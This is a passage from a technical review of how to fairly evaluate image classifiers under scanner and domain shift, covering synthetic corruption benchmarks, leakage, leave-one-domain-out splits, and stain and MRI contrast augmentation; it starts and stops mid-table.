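| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
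| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix, which overlays chains of common transforms, look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. (The last three rows come from networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their improvements over the first row are less exact.)

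Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as their architecture or more data, showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, and three of them did better. This suggests that the new set is not simply harder. However, the averages depend a good deal on which corruptions are in the set. If two of the ten were left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%.

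All seven methods still beat ordinary training on the full set, so the synthetic gain on ImageNet-C was overstated but real. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions, like data, into one group for development and a dissimilar group for the final test. That would deal with overlap between transforms, but it would not show how a model does in real conditions, because both groups are still synthetic.

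### The dispute over synthetic and natural robustness

Researchers had already been debating whether results on synthetic distortions carry over to real conditions. The debate began with *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin, but the advantage did not extend to similar distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

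Training on a variety of distortions didn't make networks accurate on a type of noise they hadn't seen. Two further networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one of the two noise types left out. Both became accurate on all eight but reached only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise itself exceeded 70%. These were fairly small networks with no pretraining, so the size of the failure may not carry over to current foundation models.

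Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic with real changes in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The real changes included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, which makes comparisons misleading. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one, using only models with no special robustness training. They define *effective robustness* as

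ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

A model with an effective robustness (ρ) of 0 does exactly as well under the shift as its standard accuracy predicts. Across the other models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. Only training on much larger and more varied data gave broad benefits, and those were small and inconsistent.

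A training method can produce a positive ρ and still lower accuracy on the shifted test. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without it. The average ρ was positive because adversarially trained models were more accurate on this test than their poor standard accuracy predicted.

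Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues were more hopeful in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), which first circulated at about the same time as the work of Taori's group. They collected ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training photographs by passing them through image-to-image networks, and found that it helped on this test set. Taori and colleagues checked this and largely agreed. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, although the best models with extra data reached 29.1.

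The two groups used different real test sets and different synthetic changes. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this could explain the conflict, because training on a synthetic change may help only with real changes that resemble it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on real data. The dispute is also weak evidence about generators fitted to real devices, since nobody had fitted the corruptions to ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R, and a shift from photographs to paintings is very different from an acquisition shift.

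Later work has mostly examined which synthetic tests predict performance under which real conditions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a procedure for selecting corruptions, and the selected corruptions predict robustness to natural changes better than existing benchmarks do. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares models that label every pixel in images of road scenes. The models' average scores over 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on real photographs of night, rain, snow and fog.

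The individual results vary widely. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.270). Synthetic frost (0.680) predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so the name of a corruption does not reliably indicate what it tests.

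Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. That seems too strong. Their correlations use raw scores, so part of the agreement may only reflect that better models do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues had corrected for. They also compared models trained on a standard set of road scenes, not models retrained on the corruptions in the test.

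### Generators that test models they did not train

A synthetic test can be quite accurate when the model has never trained on the generator's output. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) show this for tabular patient and customer data in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. They usually fit a generator to the real test set, then draw a much larger synthetic set from it to estimate how a finished model performs on small subgroups or after a shift.

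One experiment used models trained on American cancer patients and estimated their accuracy on British ones. It assumed that the British distribution of a few variables, such as age, was known, and the generator filled in the rest from American data. The average error of the estimate was 0.023, compared with 0.258 when the accuracy on the American test set was used as the estimate. The method relies on the known variables having about the same relation to all the others in both countries. If developers then retrained a model on the synthetic patients, information from the test set would leak into training, because the generator learned from that set.

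RadEdit is a diffusion model that makes local edits to a medical image according to a text instruction, so that developers can see how another model responds. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) change the whole image instead. Their generator treats the scanner as one cause of an image's appearance. It encodes an X-ray as hidden numbers, changes the scanner label, and decodes the same numbers with the new label. The result is meant to be the X-ray that the other scanner would have taken of the same patient.

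They compared the predictions of this test with real changes of scanner. For chest X-rays, they trained nine pneumonia classifiers on images from a Philips scanner and nine on images from an IDC scanner, using three architectures with three random seeds each. They tested each classifier on counterfactual images of the other scanner and on real images from it. The real images had the same mix of ages and share of pneumonia as the original test set. For comparison, they also altered the original test images in five simple ways, such as changing the contrast or adding blur.

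The predicted change in performance correlated with the real change at 0.93 for the counterfactual images and 0.30 for sharpening, the best simple alteration. The counterfactuals also correctly predicted that the classifiers trained on Philips images would do better on IDC images, and that those trained on IDC images would do worse on Philips images.

The figure of 0.93 pools these two groups, and two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if there is no agreement within either group. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of classifiers, was only 0.49. It would have been about 0.53 if the test had separated the groups perfectly and ordered the classifiers within each group at random. So the test predicted well which change of scanner would do harm, but there is little sign that it could pick the better of two classifiers facing the same change. It may have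 done so to some extent in an experiment that changed the scanner and the patient's recorded sex together, where τ was 0.83, compared with about 0.77 for perfect separation of the four groups and random order within them.

On mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. The counterfactuals got the direction of the change right in 96% of cases but underestimated the drops. For one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, their average error was 0.031 in AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 for a simple brightness curve.

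The generator was trained on images from the target scanners, but not on the diagnoses or on images of the test patients. The result therefore applies only to scanners from which developers already have unlabelled images.

### Would the test still work after retraining?

Stammel and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on counterfactual images. There are good reasons to expect the correlation to fall if somebody did.

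A classifier's real drop on a new scanner is S + M, where S comes from differences that the generator reproduces and M from differences that it misses. The synthetic test measures only S. If S and M are independent and have standard deviations of 4 points and 1 point across a group of classifiers, the correlation between the test and the real drop is 4/√(4² + 1²), or 0.97. Retraining on the generator's output makes all the classifiers nearly insensitive to the differences it reproduces. If the standard deviation of S falls to 0.5 points while that of M stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. The generator is as realistic as before, but the real drop now varies between classifiers mostly because of scanner differences that the generator misses. The mammogram results suggest that M can be substantial.

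Taori and colleagues found that models' robustness to blur and brightness changes correlated relatively well with their robustness to real shifts between datasets. However, models trained on blur or brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness to those real shifts, so the correlation across existing models did not mean that training on the synthetic changes would help.

All the classifiers in the X-ray study had trained with ordinary augmentation, including colour changes and blur. When Stammel and colleagues tested them with similar simple alterations, the tests underestimated the real drop on Philips images. They point out that such tests can overestimate robustness because the alterations resemble those used in training. Circularity, as well as realism, may therefore contribute to the gap between 0.93 and 0.30, and retraining on counterfactuals would put the counterfactual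 test at the same disadvantage. However, the simple alterations were stronger than those usually used in training, so circularity probably does not explain the whole gap.

### A crossed design

Developers can measure circularity with two generators, A and B. They train one model with A, one with B and one with neither, then test all three on images from A, images from B and held-out real domains. The error rates below are hypothetical.

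| Hypothetical error (%) | Test on A | Test on B | Held-out real domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with neither | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Trained with A | 8 | 26 | 24 |
| Trained with B | 20 | 9 | 17 |

Training with A cuts error by 22 points on A's own images, but by only 2 points on B's images and 1 point on real data, so nearly all of the improvement is specific to A. Training with B cuts error by 19 points on B's own images, 10 points on A's and 8 points on real data. Developers who tested only on A's images would have picked the model trained with A, even though the model trained with B has the lowest error on real data.

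If each model had improved a lot on the other's generator but not on real data, the likely explanation would be a fault shared by generators A and B. This can easily happen if both learned from the same few scanners. It is therefore better to fit the generators to different real domains and to choose ones that work differently, such as a stain equation and a learned image translator. Developers can check the overlap with the minimal sample distance, although that depends on the features of one network.

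The comparison is fair only if all three models train for the same length of time. Accuracy rose when Geirhos and colleagues added a second distortion to their networks' training, but they had also doubled the training time, which they suspect explains much of the improvement. The model trained with neither generator should have ordinary augmentation, because developers would otherwise use it. Testing all three models on unaltered images from the original domains would also show whether error there rises enough to cancel out the benefit.

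Developers who use the scores on B to choose A's settings can no longer treat B as an independent test. The same is true of the real domains, which take some care to keep separate. If the real images come from only one or two new scanners, the last column will also be uncertain, but it is still the only one that measures the real gain. The other two mainly help to explain that gain.

### Legitimate uses of the same generator

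A test with the training generator can still confirm that the training took effect. If the error on generated images hardly falls, the training code may have a bug, the network may be too small, or the generator may be destroying the evidence for the label. Developers can plot the error against each generator setting to find out which. For example, if the error rises sharply once the eosin drops below 40% of its normal intensity, the tumour may no longer be recognisable there and the envelope may be too wide.

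The same test is useful for catching accidental changes. When a team updates its software or retrains the model on new slides, it can rerun the test on a fixed set of generated images to see whether the model has lost an ability.

Testing with the training generator can also save real test data. A model that fails on moderate changes from that generator is unlikely to cope with a new scanner that changes the same things, so developers can reject it without using any held-out slides. A model that passes still needs testing on real held-out slides.

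## What makes a test on held-out real conditions fair?

A test on a new scanner measures the real gain only if nothing about that scanner influenced the model. Developers therefore divide their real domains into three groups. The training domains supply labelled images, the calibration domains supply the measurements that set the envelope of synthetic variation, and the test domains supply the final score.

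### A split with six scanners

Suppose the developers of the tissue classifier have slides from six scanners, A to F. In the first round, they train on labelled slides from A and B, measure C, D and E, and test on F. They can also measure A and B, but they should keep labelled slides from C, D and E out of training. Otherwise, an improvement on F might come from the extra real slides rather than the generator.

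They then repeat the process with each of the other scanners as the test scanner, which is called leave-one-domain-out evaluation. When A or B is the test scanner, another scanner replaces it in training.

The developers have to refit the envelope in every round without the test scanner. Suppose the six scanners have log-gains of −0.20, −0.05, 0.00, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. An envelope fitted once, from the lowest to the highest of all six, would contain every scanner, so no round would test the model outside the envelope, where the method is most likely to fail. If the developers leave out the test scanner, the scanners at −0.20 and 0.40 each fall outside the envelope in their own rounds. That is two rounds in six, which matches the one-in-three chance that a new scanner falls outside the range of five others. The developers also have to refit anything else they learn from the images, so they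 need to train a learned generator six times.

The developers need a second loop inside the first to choose the envelope's width. When F is the test scanner, they can fit an envelope without E, train with several widths, and compare the results on E. They repeat this with C and D held out in turn, pick the width with the best average, refit on A to E, and test on F once. This requires some labelled slides from C, D and E, for validation only. Without them, the developers should fix a rule for the width in advance, such as using the 95% prediction interval.

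Lee (2026), in *Robust Cardiac MRI Segmentation under Unseen Vendor Shift*, used a simpler version of this split for heart scans. Lee fitted the generator and trained the segmentation network on scans from two vendors, tested on two others, and did not use the test vendors to choose which saved version of the network to keep. The best configuration that generated images during training raised the Dice score from 0.7801 to 0.7822 on one unseen vendor and from 0.7261 to 0.7339 on the other. These gains are small, and part of them may be luck if Lee picked that configuration by its scores on the unseen vendors.

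### Choosing settings without the test domain

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined how the choice of settings affects results. Researchers had tested many domain generalisation algorithms, but with different networks and datasets, and some didn't say how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package that tests every algorithm under the same conditions. They compared nine algorithms on seven image collections, trying 20 random settings per algorithm and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

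They chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on spare images from the training domains;
- by leaving out each training domain in turn, like the inner loop above;
- by accuracy on images from the test domain, which they call oracle selection and do not consider a valid way to benchmark.

Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images, had average accuracies of 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% respectively. No algorithm beat it by more than one percentage point under any of the three.

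The inner loop's low figure comes mostly from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in one domain. Without that dataset, the three averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, so the study is only weak evidence against the inner loop.

Colored MNIST also shows how oracle selection can distort a comparison. With settings chosen on spare images from the training domains, the IRM algorithm was 51.8% accurate and ordinary training was 52.0% accurate. With oracle selection, they were 70.2% and 58.5% accurate. Comparing IRM with oracle selection to ordinary training without it would suggest an improvement of 18 points, although IRM was no better than ordinary training when neither used oracle selection.

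Most of DomainBed's collections have only four to six domains, and some of their shifts are artificial or unlikely in practice, such as from photographs to cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has ten datasets with more realistic shifts, such as between hospitals, wildlife cameras or writers of product reviews. Most also have validation domains that are in neither the training nor the test set. Choosing settings on these domains worked at least as well as choosing them on the training domains, the opposite of DomainBed's result. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because their datasets tend to have many more domains (the wildlife images come from 323 cameras).

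The WILDS benchmark includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy, and leaves out a driving dataset on which they showed no substantial loss. It is therefore useful for comparing remedies, but not for estimating how often domain shift causes a serious problem.

Researchers still use much the same protocol as DomainBed. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) leaves out one domain at a time, reserves 20% of each training domain to choose the model, and averages over three random seeds. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) standardises the networks, splits and selection rules for nine methods that combine several types of input.

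Under these rules, researchers can still use earlier test results to narrow the range of settings they try. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that the advantage of oracle selection shrinks when one choice of settings must serve several test domains. On three domains of NICO++, a collection of photographs with different backgrounds, the advantage fell from 1.26 points with a separate choice for each domain to 0.72 with one choice for all three. This is a reason to set the width of the tissue classifier's envelope by the same rule in all six rounds.

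Even a careful team learns something each time it sees a test score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers repeatedly evaluate on the supposedly unseen domain. A partial solution is to set aside one more scanner and test on it only when all decisions are final.

### Other routes of leakage

Leakage can also occur when developers fit the generator to unlabelled images from the test scanner. Although this uses no diagnoses, it turns the task into unsupervised domain adaptation. That is a reasonable approach if a hospital can send images before it starts using the model, but the resulting score doesn't apply to a scanner the generator hasn't been fitted to.

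The leak is easy to miss when someone else built the generator. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar problem in chemistry, where models identify molecules from their mass spectra. The benchmark keeps molecules that resemble the test molecules out of the training data, but some researchers used components pretrained on synthetic data from simulators that had been trained on such molecules. Developers who download a stain generator should likewise check which scanners its makers used.

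Choosing the envelope's width from the test results uses the test labels. This is tuning on the test set rather than unsupervised domain adaptation, so the score is no longer independent.

Patients or objects can also appear in both the training and test sets. If the training set includes a tumour scanned by A and the test set includes the same tumour scanned by F, the classifier may recognise the tissue. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this subject leakage when it involves people. It can make the score too high, but it does not turn the task into domain adaptation, since the model learns nothing about scanner F. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that a common benchmark of rotated digits used the same 1,000 digits for every rotation, so they gave each rotation different digits. For a similar reason, Koh and colleagues kept each burst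 of wildlife photographs together in one set.

A small amount of labelled data from the test domain can raise accuracy substantially. In Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, adding one slide from the test hospital to the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Pretraining data are the hardest to check. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the pretraining data include copies of the test images, from domain contamination, where they include other images of the same kind. The paper examines how CLIP, a widely used network that learns from images and their captions, performs on renditions such as sketches and paintings. At least 7.9% of the images in a standard pretraining set of 200 million were renditions. The share was still at least 6.4% after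 earlier researchers had removed images that closely resembled the test sets. A CLIP model trained only on natural images did noticeably worse on renditions.

Similarly, a pathology foundation model may have trained on slides from scanner F even if it has never seen the test patients. If so, the classifier has had at least as much information about F as unsupervised domain adaptation would give it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard benchmarks may be contaminated in this way, and reports that their domains are not well separated.

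It is hard to say how much contamination raises scores. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds that a CLIP-type model was 14.11 points more accurate on ImageNet images with a close match in its pretraining data than on images without one. But images that circulate widely online may also be easier to classify. In another comparison in the paper, a group of leaked images scored only 30.16%, compared with 80.37% for the whole dataset, so the groups differ in more than leakage.

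Yu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of leakage. They took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and retrained either its last layer or the whole network. On Office-Home, which has pictures in four styles, retraining only the last layer gave higher accuracy than retraining the whole network (67.9% against 65.5%). On a set of sketches, which are much less like ImageNet, it gave lower accuracy (45.9% against 77.1%). They conclude that pretraining already supplies much of what the networks need for domains similar to ImageNet. That is plausible, but retraining the whole network can also damage useful general features, which would produce the same pattern without any leakage.

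A foundation model may have seen slides from the held-out scanner during pretraining. Using the same model in every arm of a comparison only partly solves this, because if the model already copes with that scanner, the test may understate what a generator would add on a new one. Developers can ask which scanners the pretraining slides came from, or test on a scanner released after pretraining ended.

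### Counting domains instead of images

A very large test set can still contain little evidence about new domains. Suppose developers measure the gain from retraining on D scanners with n images each. If the scanners and images are independent, the variance of the average gain is

v/D + w/(D·n)

where v is the variance of the true gain between scanners and w is the variance between images from the same scanner. More images reduce only the second term.

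For example, suppose the true gain varies between scanners with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the result for a single image has a standard deviation of 50 points. Testing on 10,000 images from one scanner gives a standard error of 4.03 points, and a million images would reduce it only to 4.00. Testing on 2,000 images from each of five scanners, the same total of 10,000, gives a standard error of 1.86.

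The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 patches, but they all come from ten slides at one hospital. The test therefore can't be used to estimate v, which is how much a training method's effect varies between hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so it isn't a typical new hospital, and they warn developers not to overfit to it. Repeating the training with ten random seeds is worthwhile, since the seeds alone gave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, but it doesn't measure variation between hospitals.

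A sign test is a simple way to count domains. Suppose the retrained model does better on all five of five independent test scanners. If retraining had no real effect, a gain and a loss would be equally likely on each scanner, and the probability of five gains would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The probability of at least four gains would be 6/32, or about 19%. With three scanners, even a perfect result has a probability of 1/8. (These are one-sided probabilities, for developers who decided beforehand to look only for an improvement.)

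The scanners must be independent for this to hold. Five scanner models from one manufacturer may share the same sharpening software and behave almost like one scanner. The rounds of a leave-one-domain-out evaluation aren't fully independent either, because the test scanner in one round helps set the envelope in the others. Testing one finished, trained model on five new scanners would give better evidence.

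### Separating the device from other differences

Domains often differ in how common each label is, which can reverse the result of a comparison between classifiers. Suppose the old classifier catches 90% of tumour patches and correctly clears 70% of healthy ones, while the retrained one catches 75% and clears 80%. Retraining then lowers accuracy from 80% to 77.5% if half the patches are tumour, but raises it from 72% to 79.5% if only 10% are.

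Developers can avoid this by selecting or weighting images so that every test domain has the same mix of labels, and by reporting accuracy for each label. Koh and colleagues balanced Camelyon17 so that half the patches in each set were tumour. This was harder with the wildlife cameras, because each camera records its own mix of species and some species are missing from some sets. Matching the label mix helps isolate the effect of the device, but a hospital also needs to know how the model performs at its own rate of disease.

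Some test domains are also harder than others for any model. In a WILDS dataset of wheat fields, for example, the plants grow more densely in some regions, which makes the wheat heads difficult to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of images from the training and test regions. It was 63.3% accurate on the test regions, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without images from them. The difference of 13.7 points is a rough estimate of how much accuracy a generator could recover. The mixed model cannot count as a competitor, because it used the test domain.

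Paired recordings, such as the same slides scanned on A and F, isolate the effect of the device better than matching does. The training data must not include scans of those slides from either scanner. For brain scans, the equivalent is a travelling-subject dataset, in which the same people are scanned on several scanners. Feng, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *CATNUS*, used such datasets to test a model that outlines the parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They also scanned ten healthy people twice, six months apart, to measure how much the outlines changed between sessions. Repeat scans like these on one scanner are a useful baseline, because some of the difference found between scanners would also appear between sessions on the same scanner.

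A model can give the same answer on both scanners and still be wrong. Paired slides also leave out the other things that change at a new hospital. A fair evaluation would therefore include paired slides to measure the scanner's effect and ordinary slides from new hospitals to measure overall performance.

### Averages, worst domains and in-domain accuracy

Suppose retraining changes accuracy on five scanners by +6, +5, +4, +3 and −8 points. The average gain is 2 points, but a hospital with the fifth scanner would be better off with the old model. Developers should therefore report the result for every domain, or at least the worst result alongside the average.

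In the WILDS review dataset, a model that predicts star ratings was 71.9% accurate for the average reviewer but only 53.8% accurate for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. A percentile is more useful than the minimum here because, among thousands of reviewers, the lowest accuracy may come from someone with very few reviews.

The worst result also depends on which domains are in the test, so a claim about the worst case means little without a list of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this with Colored MNIST. Models did well in two domains where colour predicted the label in the same way, and badly in a third where the relation was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual relation left a large gap between the worst and the median result, but adding one with the reversed relation made the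 gap much smaller.

Koh and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the original domains as well as on new ones, because a model may do better on a new scanner only because it is more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness that corrects for this. Suppose ordinary models with 90% accuracy on the original scanners reach 70% on the new one, and those with 94% reach 76%. A retrained model reaches 93% on the original scanners and 75% on the new one. A straight line through the ordinary models' results predicts 74.5% for the new scanner, so only half a point of the retrained model's five-point gain over the 90% model is effective robustness.

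The hospital still benefits from all five points, but a better network or more slides from the original scanners might have given it most of them without anyone measuring how scanners differ. Developers need a fair number of ordinary models to fit the line. If they have only two or three, they should report both accuracies instead. The two accuracies can also diverge. Lee's first approach, which generated all the images before training, substantially improved accuracy on the original vendors but not consistently on the new ones.

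### What to compare the method with

To find out whether fitting the range was worthwhile, developers need at least five versions of the model:

| Version | Additional training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | None | Shows whether generated variation helps at all |
| Hand-set ranges | Variation within ranges chosen by judgement | Shows whether measuring the scanners was worth the effort |
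| Fitted ranges | Variation within the measured envelope | The method under test |
| Exaggerated ranges | Variation well beyond the measured envelope | Shows whether staying close to real conditions matters |
| Real data | Labelled slides that cost as much as the fitted generator | Shows whether the generator was a good use of the budget |

The three versions with generated variation should use the same generator and differ only in their ranges. Otherwise, a better image transform could be mistaken for a better range. All five versions should have the same number of training steps and tuning attempts. With six test scanners and three random seeds, the comparison takes 90 training runs, not counting any inner loop to choose the envelope's width.

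The real-data version is the easiest to treat unfairly. Its budget should include the time engineers spent measuring scanners and building the generator, since the same money could have paid pathologists to label slides. Those slides can come from the calibration scanners, which the developers already had access to, but not from the test scanner. The result also depends on local costs, so a hospital network with many labelled slides and a start-up with few could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same accuracies.

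## Does it work in medical imaging?

Networks trained on measured variation usually do better on scanners not represented in their training images, by a fraction of a point to about ten points on the usual scores. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because researchers have often included the test scanners in the measurements used to set the range of variation. Several of the best recent results in pathology also come from real paired scans rather than a generator.

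### Brain MRI: changing the contrast tissue by tissue

MRI brightness has no fixed scale, and the contrast between grey and white matter depends on the scanner and its timing settings. A network that outlines brain structures well on one scanner may therefore misplace their edges on another. Meyer, de la Rosa and colleagues (2021) built a generator that changes the brightness of each tissue separately (*A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI*).

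In the type of scan they used, fluid is darkest, grey matter is in the middle and white matter is brightest. They fit the brightness values of each scan with a mixture of three normal distributions, roughly one per tissue, with means μ_k and standard deviations σ_k. Bayes' rule then gives p_k, the probability that a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of brightness v belongs to tissue k. The generator draws new values μ′_k and σ′_k and calculates the new brightness as

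v′ = Σ_k p_k [μ′_k + σ′_k (v − μ_k)/σ_k]

Suppose grey matter has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the generator draws a new mean of 0.55 and a new standard deviation of 0.04. A voxel of brightness 0.60 that is certainly grey matter is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 0.55 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.63. A voxel on the border between two tissues gets a blend of two such values. The anatomy stays where it was, and the method needs no tissue labels.

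To set the range, Meyer and colleagues fitted the mixture to scans from a collection of 421 patients with multiple sclerosis, taken on 29 scanner models. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the means of the three tissues had standard deviations of about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08 across these scans. During training, the generator shifts each mean up or down by a uniformly random amount, at most its standard deviation, and does the same to the variances.

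This range is only loosely fitted. The standard deviations describe differences between patients' scans, so they include the effects of age and disease as well as the scanner. The draws are also centred on each training image, so if the training scanner is unusual, half of them will make its images even more unusual. Meyer and colleagues draw values for the three tissues independently and accept that some combinations are unrealistic, partly because SynthSeg, which uses far more extreme contrasts, had worked well.

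The test scanners also helped to set the range. The main test set, 92 scans from ten scanner models, comes from the same collection of 421 patients. The generator received only a handful of standard deviations from the test scanners, and leaving those scanners out would probably have changed these values little. Still, the experiment can't show what happens on a scanner outside the calibration data.

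Researchers trained the same network on scans of either 179 healthy people, all from a single Siemens scanner, or 251 patients, from many scanners. The second set excluded every scanner model used in the tests.

| Training scans | Contrast variation | Dice on the single Siemens scanner | Dice on the ten test scanner models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | No | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| One scanner | Yes | 0.929 | 0.914 |
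| Many scanners | No | 0.916 | 0.919 |
| Many scanners | Yes | 0.923 | 0.928 |

The generator made up three quarters of the difference in performance between the network trained on one scanner and the network trained on real scans from many scanners. This comparison is approximate because the two training sets also differ in size and disease. The generator also helped the many-scanner network, which already had varied training data. The networks without contrast variation had no other augmentation, so the study doesn't show whether measured ranges are better than ranges picked by hand.

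The labels came from icobrain, a commercial program made by the company where several of the researchers worked, so these scores measure agreement with that program. On 30 scans with manual outlines, none of the networks beat icobrain.

A separate experiment compared the volumes each network measured when the same ten patients were scanned on different scanners. For the network trained on many scanners, contrast variation cut the median difference from 0.26 to 0.13 mL for the hippocampus and from 31.6 to 19.7 mL for grey matter. But for white matter, the difference rose from 49.4 to 57.5 mL. Repeat scans on one scanner differed by only about 5 mL, so most of the scanner effect on white matter remained.

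The method made results worse when the scans had a bias field, a smooth drift in brightness across the image that researchers normally correct beforehand. On uncorrected scans, contrast variation lowered the overall Dice score from 0.910 to 0.895. For the fluid-filled ventricles, the score fell from 0.941 to 0.845, and its 10th percentile fell from 0.854 to 0.554. White matter in a dim corner can be as dark as grey matter elsewhere, so the mixture assigns it to the wrong tissue and the generator shifts its brightness by the wrong amount. Measuring the range well does not prevent this, because the error is in the generator's model of the image.

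Lee's 2026 study of heart MRI scans built its generator without scans from the test vendors. Its best gains in Dice score were under 0.01, compared with 0.015 for the single-scanner network here. The organ, network and generator also differ, so excluding the test vendors may not explain the smaller gains.

### Separating a stained image into its dyes

The generator for pathology slides can be based more closely on physics, because most of a slide's colour comes from two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. Each layer of dye lets through a fraction of the light that reaches it, so the fractions multiply and their logarithms add. A pixel's optical density is a logarithm of the fraction of light that gets through, so it can be split into a hematoxylin part and an eosin part.

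The program has to find the two dye colours for each slide. The Macenko method, a common choice, plots the optical densities of all the pixels in three dimensions, one each for red, green and blue. With only two dyes, the points lie close to a plane and fan out between the directions of pure hematoxylin and pure eosin. The two edges of the fan give the dye colours. Each pixel then gives three equations for the two unknown amounts of dye, and the program takes the non-negative amounts that fit best.

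Suppose each unit of hematoxylin adds optical densities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 in red, green and blue, and each unit of eosin adds 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11. A pixel with 0.8 units of hematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin then has optical densities of 0.541, 0.857 and 0.265. It lets through 58% of red light, 42% of green and 77% of blue, so it looks purple. If the generator halves the eosin, the pixel lets through 59%, 49% and 78%. Only the green changes much, as it would in a slide from a laboratory that uses less eosin, whereas a simple brightness control would have changed all three.

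A generator can vary the amounts of dye, the dye colours or both. It can't imitate effects that depend on neighbouring pixels, such as sharpening or file compression, because it changes each pixel independently.

Researchers have used stain variation for years. Tellez and colleagues studied colour augmentation alongside stain normalisation in 2019, and other early work perturbed each slide's dye colours at random. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* argues that such methods don't explicitly address differences in optics, resolution or compression between scanners.

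### Learned translation, measured stains and colour calibration

In *Synthetic DOmain-Targeted Augmentation (S-DOTA) Improves Model Generalization in Digital Pathology*, Gullapally, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the random colours with measured ones. They estimated the dye colours of 1,631 slides from 21 laboratories and seven scanners. During training, the generator splits each patch into its dyes and rebuilds it with the pair of dye colours estimated for one of these slides.

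They compared this with using CycleGAN to translate images between scanners. They trained five translators, each for one pair of scanners, on 40 slides that both scanners had digitised. Each pair's two sets of images therefore showed the same patients, without the mismatch in disease that caused Cohen and colleagues' translators to add and remove tumours.

The third method was colour calibration, a form of harmonisation that uses the colour profile in each scanner's files to convert all images to a standard colour space. The researchers added all three methods to ordinary augmentation, which varied hue, saturation, contrast and brightness by amounts they had set by hand and tuned for the baseline.

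They trained models for four tasks in liver and prostate disease and tested them on 11 combinations of laboratory and scanner that were not in the training data. The table gives the average F1 score, multiplied by 100, over the new combinations for each task.

| Task | New combinations | Ordinary augmentation | Colour calibration | Scanner translation | Measured stains |
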